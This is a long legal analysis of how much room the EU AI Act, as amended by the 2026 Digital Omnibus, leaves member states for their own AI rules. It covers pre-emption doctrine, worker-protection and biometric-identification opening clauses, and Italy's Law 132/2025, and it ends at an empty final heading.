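# How much room the EU AI Act leaves member states for their own AI rules

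## What the AI Act harmonises and what that means for national law

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for those who develop AI systems and those who use them in their work, and it applies in all 27 member states. Some member states had begun to explore their own AI laws before 2024, and recital 3 of the Act (recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law) gives the risk of diverging national rules as a reason for acting. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Act aims to create one set of AI rules for the whole Union, but it lets national parliaments decide some matters and requires them to decide others. How much room they have depends as much on older doctrines of EU law as on the Act's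 wording.

### Regulations, floors and ceilings

The AI Act is a regulation, so under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) it applies directly in every member state. A directive, by contrast, sets a result that each member state must pass its own law to achieve. *Mitgliedstaatliche Regelungspflichten und -spielräume im Rahmen des geplanten AI Act* (2024), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, points out that a regulation can also require member states to legislate or leave them free to do so. German commentators call a regulation that needs national law to take full effect a "limping" regulation. The AI Act fits this description because it relies on member states to appoint supervisory authorities and lay down penalties.

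How strict a state may be depends on whether the EU rules are minimum or maximum harmonisation, which the form of the law does not settle. Suppose EU rules require every electric heater to pass an overheating test before it is sold. After a run of house fires, one member state wants a second test, in which the heater runs under a blanket. The state may add this test if the EU rules are minimum harmonisation, because they then set only a minimum standard. If they are maximum harmonisation, the state must admit any heater that has passed the EU test, however good its reasons for wanting another.

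Even a floor can restrict member states more than this suggests. *Enough of Fairness* (Nowag and Patiño, 2025) describes the Gallaher case, which concerned British rules on health warnings on cigarette packets. The EU Court of Justice held that a state could impose stricter rules on its own products, but had to accept packets from other member states that met the EU minimum. By that reasoning, the blanket test would apply only to domestically made heaters.

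### Pre-emption

Lawyers call a state's loss of the power to legislate pre-emption. It follows from how the treaties divide powers. Article 4 of the consolidated treaty text (European Union, 2012) lists the internal market as an area of shared competence, where both the Union and the member states may legislate. Under Article 2(2), however, states may act only "to the extent that the Union has not exercised its competence". They regain the power if the Union decides to stop exercising its own. National parliaments therefore can't legislate on whatever an EU law on a shared matter covers, and most disputes are about how much it covers.

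Pre-emption works together with the supremacy of EU law. Where a national rule conflicts with an EU rule, national courts must disapply the national one, deciding the case as though it did not exist. According to Nowag and Patiño, pre-emption determines whether there is a conflict, and supremacy determines which rule wins. Their example is the Ratti case of 1979. Tullio Ratti, who sold solvents in Italy, faced criminal proceedings under Italian rules that were stricter than an EU directive with which his products complied. Italy had missed the deadline for transposing the directive, so the Court of Justice held that it could not enforce its stricter law against him.

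Nowag and Patiño classify conflicts using categories from the legal scholar Robert Schütze. Under field pre-emption, EU law closes a whole area, so a national rule is pre-empted even if it contradicts no particular EU provision. Rule pre-emption is narrower and requires a direct contradiction, as in Gallaher. Obstacle pre-emption covers national rules that make an EU law harder to apply or frustrate its aim; the Court applied it in a case about the marketing and labelling of eggs. Whether an EU law occupies its field depends largely on whether it regulates the subject exhaustively. The Court once presumed that regulations were exhaustive and directives were not. It no longer does, it has no fixed list of signs, and EU laws often contain no statement of whether they are exhaustive. A court has to work out the scope of the EU law first and then check whether the national rule falls within it.

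### What the Act rests on and what it regulates

The Union can legislate only where the treaties give it a power, so every EU law states its legal basis. Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the Parliament and the Council to approximate national laws for the sake of the internal market. Its second basis, Article 16 TFEU on the protection of personal data, supports only the restrictions listed in Recital 3. These cover law enforcement use of remote biometric identification, of AI systems that assess the risk posed by individuals, and of biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by physical or behavioural traits.

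Article 114(2) excludes taxation, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employed persons from the harmonising power. The exclusion for employed persons is relevant because recruitment software is one of the Act's high-risk categories. The legislature could use Article 114 to regulate such software as a product on the market, but a general law on employees' rights would have needed a different legal basis.

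The Act's duties rise with risk. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, where that is the system's purpose or the provider has failed to build in reasonable safeguards. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet detailed requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and risk management. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices; others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses a CV-screening tool to show who bears the duties: its developer is the provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer. Certain other systems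 are subject to transparency duties; providers of image or text generators, for instance, must mark the output as artificial. General-purpose AI models, on which developers build many different systems, have a separate chapter, and the Commission alone supervises them. Many other systems have almost no duties attached under the Act. Their providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but, since the 2026 amendments, need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

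This bottom tier is the most difficult for a national parliament, because the absence of EU duties could mean either that the Union has not addressed these systems or that it has considered them and decided they should stay unregulated.

### The rule in recital 1

Recital 1 points towards the second reading. According to its last sentence, the Act keeps member states from placing "restrictions" on how anyone develops, markets or uses AI systems, except for those that the Act has "explicitly authorised". The sentence covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk, from development to use. Taken literally, it describes maximum harmonisation, under which a member state may restrict AI only where the Act explicitly permits it.

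The difficulty is that the sentence is in a recital, and recitals are not binding, as the Bundestag researchers explain. The Court does not allow them to override the articles of a law, but they are especially important in interpreting those articles, and the Court has used them to make vague provisions more precise. The Digital Markets Act, the Union's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, has a comparable ban on further national obligations in an article, and Nowag and Patiño rely on that article when they conclude that the law is largely exhaustive. Scholars dispute how far recital 1 can support the same conclusion for the AI Act.

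### Where national law survives

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Recital 24 bases the national security exclusion on the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of member states. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so an intelligence service's system comes under the Act once a police force uses it for ordinary law enforcement. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns of legal uncertainty because national security, which is excluded, is hard to tell apart from public security, which is not. The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

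Under recital 9, the Act's obligations also leave intact national laws that limit the use of certain AI systems, if those laws fall outside the Act's scope or pursue legitimate public interests other than the Act's own. The recital's examples are labour law and the protection of minors, in so far as they are not specific to AI. A general ban on secretly monitoring employees would therefore also apply to monitoring by AI. But the Act's own aims are broad, and recital 1 lists health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among them. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) describes this as a shift from a common market to a "common regulated market", with public interests built into market law. The more public interests the Act covers, the fewer national laws can qualify by pursuing a different one.

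Within the Act's scope, member states can use its opening clauses to set their own rules. The main clauses are Article 2(11) on worker protection, Articles 5(5) and 26(10) on remote biometric identification, and Article 99 on penalties.

If no opening clause applies, a member state can still ask the Commission for a derogation under Article 114(4) to (6) TFEU. The conditions depend on whether the state wants to keep an existing rule or introduce a new one.

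- To keep a rule that predates the EU measure, the state must invoke the protection of the environment or the working environment, or one of the major needs in Article 36 TFEU, which include public morality, public policy, public security, and human life and health.
- To introduce a rule afterwards, it needs new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state which arose after the EU measure.

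In both cases the state notifies the Commission of the rule and its grounds. The Commission then has six months to approve or reject it, after checking for arbitrary discrimination, disguised restrictions on trade and obstacles to the internal market. If the Commission does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. It can extend the deadline by up to six months when the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health.

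The heater example shows how much harder the second route is. A state that already had its blanket test before the EU rules could defend it as protecting human life, but a state that introduced the test afterwards could not cite house fires, because they concern neither the environment nor the workplace. The Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so any national AI law introduced since then has to meet the stricter conditions. Discrimination, privacy and consumer protection are not among the permitted grounds. A rule on AI and safety at work might qualify if it rested on new evidence and addressed a problem specific to that state.

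### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, is based on Article 114 alone and does not change this structure. Its most visible effect is to delay the requirements for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems tied to regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. It would be risky for member states to treat the delay as freedom to pass their own rules. They recover a shared power when the Union decides to cease exercising it, and postponing companies' duties does not amount to such a decision.

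Some of the amendments affect what member states may do. A new Article 60a lets them permit real-world testing of high-risk AI in certain products governed by their own EU safety laws, provided they adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission before putting it into effect. Machinery has moved into this group, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. This gives national parliaments little extra room to legislate, because the Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules. The new bans on intimate and child abuse material still allow prosecution under national criminal law and national remedies protecting a person's image, privacy or dignity, but states must ensure that nobody is punished twice for the same conduct.

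Enforcement has become more centralised. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has exclusive competence over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For supervision that remains divided, the European Parliament and Council use recital 4 of the Omnibus to call on the Commission and national authorities to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" when they supervise sectoral and national laws. The recital presupposes that national laws will continue to exist alongside the Act, but does not change national parliaments' power to pass them.

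## How scholars and the Commission read the limits on national rules

The broad reading of recital 1 is older than the Act. After the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the law might do more to deregulate AI than to regulate it. Most later discussion of member states' room for their own rules follows their argument or responds to the problem they identified.

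### The occupied-field argument

Article 1 of the draft provided for harmonised rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service (supplying them for first use) and using them. Because it did not limit these rules to high-risk systems, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius took the occupied field to be all AI systems. The draft also defined AI systems loosely, by a list of techniques that included logic-based and statistical methods, so the field included some features of most software. Yet nearly all the duties fell on high-risk systems and a few other groups. If the Act harmonised the whole field, national parliaments would lose the power to regulate many systems for which the Union had set no requirements.

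This is unusual for EU product law. The AI Act belongs to a family of laws called the New Legislative Framework, which covers products from lifts to measuring instruments. These laws vary how manufacturers must prove compliance. Some may check their own products, while others need an outside body. The laws do not normally harmonise matters on which they impose no requirements, so those matters stay with the member states, subject to the treaty rules on free movement of goods. The draft AI Act, by contrast, would have created what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a "cliff edge". Recruitment software would be subject to detailed duties, while a system just outside Annex III would be subject to almost none, and no member state could add any.

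### Selling AI and using it

They saw little doubt that the draft fully harmonised the marketing of all AI systems. A state would therefore need the Commission's approval under the Article 114 derogations to cap the carbon footprint of AI systems sold on its territory, or to require that disabled people can use them.

They found the effect on rules about use much less clear. Earlier laws in the same family placed no duties on users after installation or first use, so there was little to compare the draft with. Article 1 and recital 1 both mentioned use, which pointed towards full harmonisation. It also seemed to exclude the idea that the Act merely set a floor for all AI, and on their reading the Court of Justice does not allow a law based on Article 114 to be a general floor anyway. (They add that Stephen Weatherill, a scholar of internal market law, calls the case law on minimum harmonisation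 "a mess".)

The draft could instead be read as a partial harmonisation, which set uniform transparency rules for the use of AI and left other aspects of use to the states. The Court had read a law this way in the Philip Morris case of 2016. Tobacco companies argued that the EU's Tobacco Products Directive was invalid because it let states add requirements such as plain packaging. The Court upheld the directive by treating it as harmonising only some aspects of packaging. But the directive referred to "certain aspects" of labelling and packaging, mentioned aspects it did not regulate, and expressly let states go further on some points. The draft AI Act had no similar wording for its whole scope and only preserved other national duties on users of high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius could not say, for instance, whether France would have to disapply its 2016 law on the transparency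 of algorithms in public administration.

Even partial harmonisation would not let states regulate however they liked. A national rule on how people may use a product can count as a trade barrier if it leaves them little reason to buy the product. Italy once banned motorcycles from towing trailers. The Court found that this kept trailers designed for motorcycles off the Italian market, but accepted the ban on road safety grounds. A state that restricted the use of an AI system would have to give the same kind of justification and show that the restriction was proportionate.

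### What survived into the adopted text

The main premises survive in the final Act. Article 1(2) still provides for harmonised rules on the marketing and use of AI systems in general, and the last sentence of recital 1 remains. But the definition of an AI system is narrower. As the Deutscher Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025) explains, an AI system must now infer its outputs from the inputs it receives, and software that only executes rules written by people doesn't qualify. A benefits calculator that applies a fixed statutory formula is therefore outside the Act and outside the field in which it pre-empts national rules. Some of the French administration's algorithms presumably work this way.

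The legislature also added several provisions of the kind the draft lacked, including the opening clauses on worker protection and retrospective use of remote biometric identification. Article 26(3) keeps the draft's sentence about other national duties, which now applies to deployers of high-risk systems. Article 50(6) leaves intact other transparency obligations that national law imposes on deployers, which largely answers the worry about France. Recital 9 protects some national laws that limit the use of AI.

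These additions make it harder to argue that the Act regulates the use of AI exhaustively. But they can also support the opposite conclusion, because the legislature would hardly have needed to let states protect workers if states were already free to restrict the use of AI.

### Who accepts the broad reading

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, takes the occupied-field argument further than Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did. It calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" that covers virtually the whole policy space of AI systems while regulating only a fraction of them. On this view, the Act's main effect is to displace national power over AI, which debate about the detailed duties misses. It argues that people discuss the Act as a set of safeguards when its real purpose is to prevent a fragmented market, and that they can't debate its future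 honestly until they recognise this. The article does not present this argument as an objection to harmonisation.

In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act for international lawyers, Smuha (2025) restates the ban in recital 1 as a consequence of harmonisation. She does not discuss whether a recital can have that effect. Her account is good evidence of how specialists commonly understand the Act, but it adds no separate argument for the broad reading.

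The Commission set out its position in May 2024, when the Bundestag's digital committee was preparing a hearing on how much room the Act leaves member states. The Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses* (2024) describes the requirements for AI systems as fully harmonised, so member states cannot elaborate them in national law unless the Act expressly allows it. This answer refers to placing systems on the market and putting them into service, and does not mention use.

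The European Commission went further in another answer, about a national transparency register that would extend beyond high-risk systems. It replied that the Act fully harmonises the obligations for using AI systems as well as those for placing them on the market. Although this premise would support a stronger conclusion, the Commission only advised against extra national registration duties, without calling them unlawful, and offered to discuss voluntary measures with the member states. It left more room for national rules on enforcement, saying that national law may specify the procedures and powers of supervisory authorities, including a way for affected people to complain.

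None of this binds a court. The Commission's view still matters in practice, because it decides whether to bring proceedings against a member state.

### How much weight recital 1 can bear

The best argument for a narrower reading is that no article of the AI Act repeats the ban in recital 1, but the rules on recitals do not settle the matter. The cases that the Bundestag researchers cite, such as Nilsson (1998) and Karen Millen Fashions (2014), only stop a recital from overriding an article, and recital 1 does not contradict any article. A court could use it to interpret Article 1(2), which already mentions the use of AI systems without qualification. Recitals have had large effects in this way. In Sturgeon (2009), the Court relied partly on a recital to extend compensation from cancelled flights to long-delayed ones, though no article of the EU's air passenger regulation granted it for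 delays.

The wording of recital 1 gives some support to the opposing view. The recital describes the Act as ensuring free movement, "thus preventing" national restrictions. Read closely, this describes the effect of the Act's rules and does not add another rule. Where the Act has no rules on how people use a system, nothing in it would prevent national restrictions on that use. Recital 8 also supports this view, since it refers to rules on the marketing and use of "certain AI systems". The Court relied on a similar phrase in Philip Morris, although that phrase appeared in an article, not a recital.

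A comparison with the Digital Markets Act also favours the narrower reading. Article 1(5) of that law forbids member states to impose further obligations on "gatekeepers", the platforms it regulates, for the purpose of ensuring contestable and fair markets. It still lets states regulate these companies on matters outside the law's scope, provided the duties do not result from their gatekeeper status. The EU legislature adopted this express ban two years before the AI Act, but did not include one in the AI Act's articles. The Digital Markets Act's ban is also narrower than recital 1 of the AI Act, because it depends on the purpose of the national rule. However, an EU law can pre-empt national rules without an express ban, so the lack of one in the AI Act's articles weakens the broad reading but does not refute it.

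Supporters of the broad reading can point to Article 95, which requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. The article suggests that the legislature did consider these systems and chose voluntary measures for them, in which case a binding national rule would undo that choice.

The German legal scholar Christoph Krönke describes the Act as neither comprehensive nor exhaustive. As the Deutscher Bundestag paper reports it, his argument concerns other EU laws rather than national powers. A product must comply with every EU law that applies to it, so an AI system in a medical device must also meet the rules on medical devices. The provisions that the paper cites alongside Krönke preserve EU law on data protection, consumer protection and product safety. They give little indication of what a national parliament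 may add, except where one of those other laws gives it a power. The General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets states set further conditions for processing health and biometric data, and those conditions can apply to AI.

Matteo Paolanti argues more directly for national room in *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), writing that the Act leaves states "substantial discretion in key areas", which he lists as national security, institutional design and sector-specific applications. The Act excludes national security and expressly leaves much of the institutional design to the states, so neither is in dispute. Sector-specific rules are contested, and Paolanti does not explain how recital 1 would allow them. He also worries about the result, which he calls "harmonized fragmentation".

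The broad reading is convincing for the marketing of AI systems, where the Act's subject matter, the product laws it belongs with and the Commission's position all support it. For the use of systems that are not high-risk, the broad reading depends heavily on one sentence in a recital, and the Act's articles support arguments on both sides.

### Three national laws

Suppose a member state bans the sale of a chatbot that suggests recipes, because its parliament believes such tools make people worse at cooking. The Act requires little of the provider beyond making sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system. The ban would almost certainly fail, because it restricts marketing, where the broad reading is strongest, and protecting cooking skills is not a ground for a derogation. Even if the Act left the matter open, a complete ban is about as severe a trade restriction as a state can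 adopt, and the state would have to show that a milder measure, such as a warning, was not enough.

A register of the AI systems that a state's own administration uses is a closer case. The Commission advises against it, and public authorities must already register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. But such a register need not stop any agency from using any system, so it is doubtful whether it is a "restriction". It also closely resembles the transparency obligations for deployers that Article 50(6) preserves. A state could probably defend the register if the duty fell only on its own agencies. The defence would be much weaker if companies had to file technical documents before selling to the state, because the register would then be a condition of marketing.

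The third law forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their ethnic origin, whoever or whatever makes the decision, so landlords may not use tenant-screening software that discriminates. If the state relied on recital 9, it could hardly argue that the law pursues a different public interest from the Act, since, as Smuha notes, non-discrimination is one of the Act's central concerns. It could more easily argue that the law falls outside the Act's scope, because the law regulates letting decisions and AI is only one way to make them. EU directives also require states to prohibit ethnic discrimination in housing, and the AI Act does not displace those directives. The law is therefore compatible with the Act on any plausible reading. If parliament added a duty to test screening software for bias before using it, the validity of that AI-specific duty would depend on how far the Act harmonises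 rules on using AI.

### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy was the first member state to pass a comprehensive AI law, and the Commission examined the bill before parliament adopted it. According to the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of the Italian parliament, the government submitted the bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024. Italy also had to notify the Commission of the bill under Directive 2015/1535. This directive requires states to submit drafts of technical rules and of rules on online services, so that the Commission and other states can object to trade barriers before they exist. If a state fails to notify such a rule, national courts may not enforce it against anyone.

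On 4 November 2024 the Commission responded with a detailed opinion, the stronger of its two kinds of objection. This lengthens the period during which the state may not adopt its draft and requires the state to report what it intends to do about the objections. According to Burelli (2025), a commentary on the opinion, the Commission objected mainly to two provisions of the bill. Article 5(1)(d) favoured AI suppliers that processed critical public data in data centres on Italian territory. Article 23 required labels on AI-generated content, a subject that the AI Act's transparency rules cover. Burelli also discusses four other possible breaches of the AI Act.

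The Senate approved an amended bill on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies amended it again on 25 June. Agrati (2025) compared the versions that summer and found that the text had not moved far from the original proposal. Some changes still mattered for its relationship with EU law. The government's draft, *ddl intelligenza artificiale* (2024), called only for interpretation in conformity with EU law in general. A parliamentary amendment replaced this with a reference to the AI Act itself, a change that the commentary *Principi e finalità della legge italiana* welcomes. The adopted law also has no article on labelling AI-generated content.

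The most significant addition to Italy's AI law is Article 3(5). According to Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law*, it rules out obligations beyond those in EU law and stems from the Commission's scrutiny. Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) accordingly describes the law's 28 articles as complementing the AI Act without adding obligations. The Senate gave the law its final approval on 17 September 2025, and it took effect on 10 October.

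That description oversimplifies some of the articles. Article 13 allows lawyers, accountants and other professionals to use AI only for supporting tasks, with human intellectual work predominating, and requires them to tell clients which AI systems they use. The duty to inform clients is a transparency obligation for deployers, so Article 50(6) of the AI Act probably protects it. Article 50(6) does not protect the limit to supporting tasks, which is an AI-specific restriction on use and covers many systems that are not high-risk.

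Article 3(4) of the Italian law raises a similar problem. It prohibits uses of AI that could prejudice democratic institutions or the freedom of democratic debate. Verfassungsblog praises it as a constitutional safeguard but asks who would decide when AI "prejudices" debate. Protecting democracy is also one of the AI Act's stated aims, so the prohibition is hard to defend as serving a different public interest. An Italian court could avoid a conflict by using Article 3(5) to read both provisions as principles that create no new duties, though they would then achieve little.

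The Court of Justice is not known to have ruled on how far the AI Act pre-empts national law. The Commission could bring the question to the Court by suing a member state under Article 258 TFEU. A national court could also refer the question, perhaps in a case where an Italian lawyer faces disciplinary proceedings for leaving too much of the work to a chatbot.

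## Where states may go further: workers and biometric identification

The dispute about national rules on use matters less for employers' use of AI and for remote biometric identification, because the AI Act expressly lets member states adopt stricter rules on both. For remote biometric identification, states may also permit some uses that the Act otherwise bans.

### What Article 2(11) allows

Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI. They may also encourage or allow collective agreements that do so. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such clause, and the European Parliament proposed one in June 2023. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments left Article 2(11) unchanged.

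The clause treats new laws like old ones, so a state can pass one without the Commission's approval or new scientific evidence, both of which a derogation under Article 114 TFEU would require. It covers every AI system an employer uses, whether high-risk or not. The national law may also be specific to AI. Recital 9 protects labour law only where it is "not specific to AI systems", but that limit does not apply here, because the recital describes a separate, more general protection and a recital cannot narrow an article.

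"More favourable" means that states may only strengthen workers' protection. They could not, for instance, excuse small firms from the Act's duty to tell workers about high-risk systems. It is less clear how to judge a law that helps some workers and harms others. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, contain an example of this problem but do not discuss it. The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission writes that a state may remove the medical exception. Elsewhere the guidelines describe helping autistic employees as a legitimate medical use. Those employees would lose a tool under the stricter law, so the Commission seems to consider whether a law protects workers in general, not whether every worker gains.

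The clause also covers only employers' use of AI. It does not mention the design or sale of AI systems, and the Commission considers the requirements for marketing them fully harmonised. A law under Article 2(11) should therefore regulate what employers do with a system and set no conditions the product must meet before sale.

Article 2(11) removes only the AI Act as an obstacle. A national law must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the treaty rules on free movement.

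### Scheduling software and recruitment software

A state might require shops to get the agreement of the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, before using AI to plan shifts. This law would fit comfortably within Article 2(11) because it binds employers, concerns their use of AI, and gives staff a say that the AI Act does not. Recital 92 separately preserves national duties to inform and consult workers about AI, but Article 2(11) is the better basis because a right to refuse is stronger than a right to be consulted. Software companies may lose some customers when works councils refuse, but that alone does not make the law a rule on marketing. If anyone challenges it as a trade barrier, worker protection is a strong justification.

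If a state required recruitment software to pass a national bias test before sale, Article 2(11) would not cover the requirement. The test might well help job applicants, but it would bind the provider and keep untested products off the market. The Act already sets requirements for recruitment software as a high-risk system, so full harmonisation excludes this kind of second, national certificate.

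The state could redraft the law so that it formally regulates only use, by forbidding employers from using uncertified software. But providers would still have to get the certificate, since no employer could use their product without it, and a court would probably consider that effect. It would be safer to require each employer to check its own hiring results for discrimination and stop using a tool that causes it.

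Even the safer version leaves it unclear whether job applicants count as workers. The European Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition in the "workplace" as covering candidates, because the imbalance of power already exists during hiring. The same reasoning would make sense under Article 2(11), but that article refers to "workers", a narrower word.

### National labour rules and the dispute about the Act's value

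Spain has had a rule of this kind since 2021. Its Workers' Statute entitles works councils to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms and AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. Article 26(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, only requires employers to tell workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk system. Employers need not explain how the system reaches its results. Because Spain's rule is specific to AI and also covers systems that are not high-risk, Spain would naturally rely on Article 2(11) to keep it.

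Germany's Works Constitution Act comes close to the scheduling example. It gives works councils a right of co-determination over how working hours are distributed and over technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance. These rights apply to all software, so recital 9 also supports them. A 2021 amendment specific to AI presumes that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system.

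National rules protecting workers matter more since the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, because its delay for high-risk systems also postpones the duty to inform workers. A state that wants this duty to apply before December 2027 can enact it under Article 2(11) of the AI Act.

Labour-law scholars disagree about how much the AI Act does for workers. Yusifli (2025), in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argues that a law built on product safety cannot deal with the unequal power of employers and workers. In her view, the value of the Act's information duties depends on national labour law and on how well workers are organised, both of which vary widely. She adds that many workers learn of an AI system only after the decision to use it has been made. She cites other scholars who expect data protection law to be more useful. She proposes additional rules for particular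 sectors. Article 2(11) lets states adopt such rules but does not require them to, so the differences she describes could grow.

Yusifli also calls the medical and safety exception for emotion recognition a big loophole through which employers could collect sensitive data. The Commission interpreted the exception narrowly in guidelines published the same year. Medical use is limited to certified medical devices, and employers may not use the exception to monitor general stress levels or detect burnout. But the guidelines do not bind courts, so a state that shares her concern has a reason to close the medical exception by law.

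### Real-time identification: a ban that states can lift

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, such as streets, stations and stadiums. Article 5(5) lets a state authorise it within limits. If parliament does nothing, the ban stays in force. A state can authorise the technology for three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
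- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, which includes murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime.

For the third purpose, the offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the state concerned, whatever sentence the suspect is likely to receive. If an environmental offence carries up to five years in one country and three in its neighbour, only the first country could let its police look for the suspect this way. Partly for this reason, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* expects practice to diverge between states. It also notes that some states treat the search for missing persons as an administrative matter, not as law enforcement, so the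 ban does not apply to these searches and the GDPR governs them.

Every use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people it targets. In the European Commission's example, the police may install cameras capable of facial recognition at a railway station without authorisation under Article 5, but they need it once they have indications that a terrorist will arrive by train and want to identify him.

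Member states choose the authority in national law, but their choice is limited. In the 2021 Prokuratuur case, the Court of Justice held that a public prosecutor involved in an investigation was not independent enough to approve access to data for that investigation. The Commission suggests applying similar standards here, which could rule out prosecutors and investigating judges who supervise the police work concerned.

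In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. According to the Commission, this includes any reference database built for the search. In urgent cases the police may also register the system in the EU database later, but they must still assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it.

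Scholars and activists disagree about how targeted a search must be. Article 5(2) allows the technology only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, infers in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that the police must already know whom they are looking for. This is hard to reconcile with the third purpose, which mentions identifying suspects as well as locating them. The case against general watchlists is stronger. The Commission gives the example of a police van scanning faces outside a football stadium for anyone on a list that ranges from serious criminals to people suspected of fraud, when the police have no information that any of them will attend. It accepts that the police could lawfully look for some of these people but considers the list too broad.

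### What the national law must contain

A state that authorises real-time identification must specify in law which of the three purposes it permits and for which offences. The law must also regulate how the police request authorisation, how the authority grants it and who supervises the use. The Commission suggests adding provisions such as minimum accuracy rates, limits on how long the police keep data, and a right to appeal against a refusal. The police must report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, which send annual reports to the Commission.

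Article 14(5) normally requires two competent people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but Union or national law may drop this requirement where it would be disproportionate. Even then, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on the match alone.

A state must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. The Commission confirms receipt, but this does not mean it considers the rules lawful. It warns that if a state misses the deadline, the law may be unenforceable in court. The Commission bases this warning on the 2019 Airbnb Ireland case, which concerned a different duty to notify, so the consequence is plausible but not settled.

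### Stricter laws and private users

The last sentence of Article 5(5) lets states introduce "more restrictive laws on the use of remote biometric identification systems", in accordance with Union law. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* reported a warning, made during the negotiations, that maximum harmonisation might weaken the protection people already had under national law. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office now describes states as free to be stricter than the Act but not laxer, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. That is right for remote biometric identification, but as a description of the whole Act it would contradict the Commission's position on full harmonisation.

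EDRi suggests that a state can be stricter by authorising only one purpose, removing offences from the list, raising the four-year threshold to six, or abolishing the urgency exception. A state can also ban real-time identification. As long as no law authorises the technology, a ban changes nothing in practice, but a later government would have to repeal the ban before allowing it.

EDRi argues that states may extend their bans to private companies and to public bodies other than the police. The wording supports this, since the sentence allowing stricter laws, unlike the rest of its paragraph, is not limited to law enforcement. But the sentence's position in that paragraph suggests the opposite, as does the Commission's explanation of "more restrictive", which refers to Article 5(1)(h) and Article 5(2) to (7), all of which concern the police. Recital 38 exempts other users from the Act's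 authorisation procedure, but this does not prevent a state from restricting them in a separate law.

States may be able to ban live facial recognition in supermarkets without winning this argument, because Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets them restrict the processing of biometric data.

EDRi goes too far, however, when it writes that the AI Act already treats all private use as prohibited. It relies on Recital 39, but the GDPR prohibition mentioned there has exceptions. According to the Commission, the Act's ban does not cover a supermarket that scans for known shoplifters, though the system is high-risk and data protection law applies. Data protection law can be enough to stop such projects. The Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning to a supermarket, and a French court found trials of facial recognition in two schools unnecessary and disproportionate.

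According to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, the Commission reminded states in February 2024 that they could also adopt stricter rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, neither of which Article 5(5) mentions. Article 2(11) covers emotion recognition by employers, but a law against shops using emotion recognition on customers would need another basis, such as the GDPR.

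### Identification after the event

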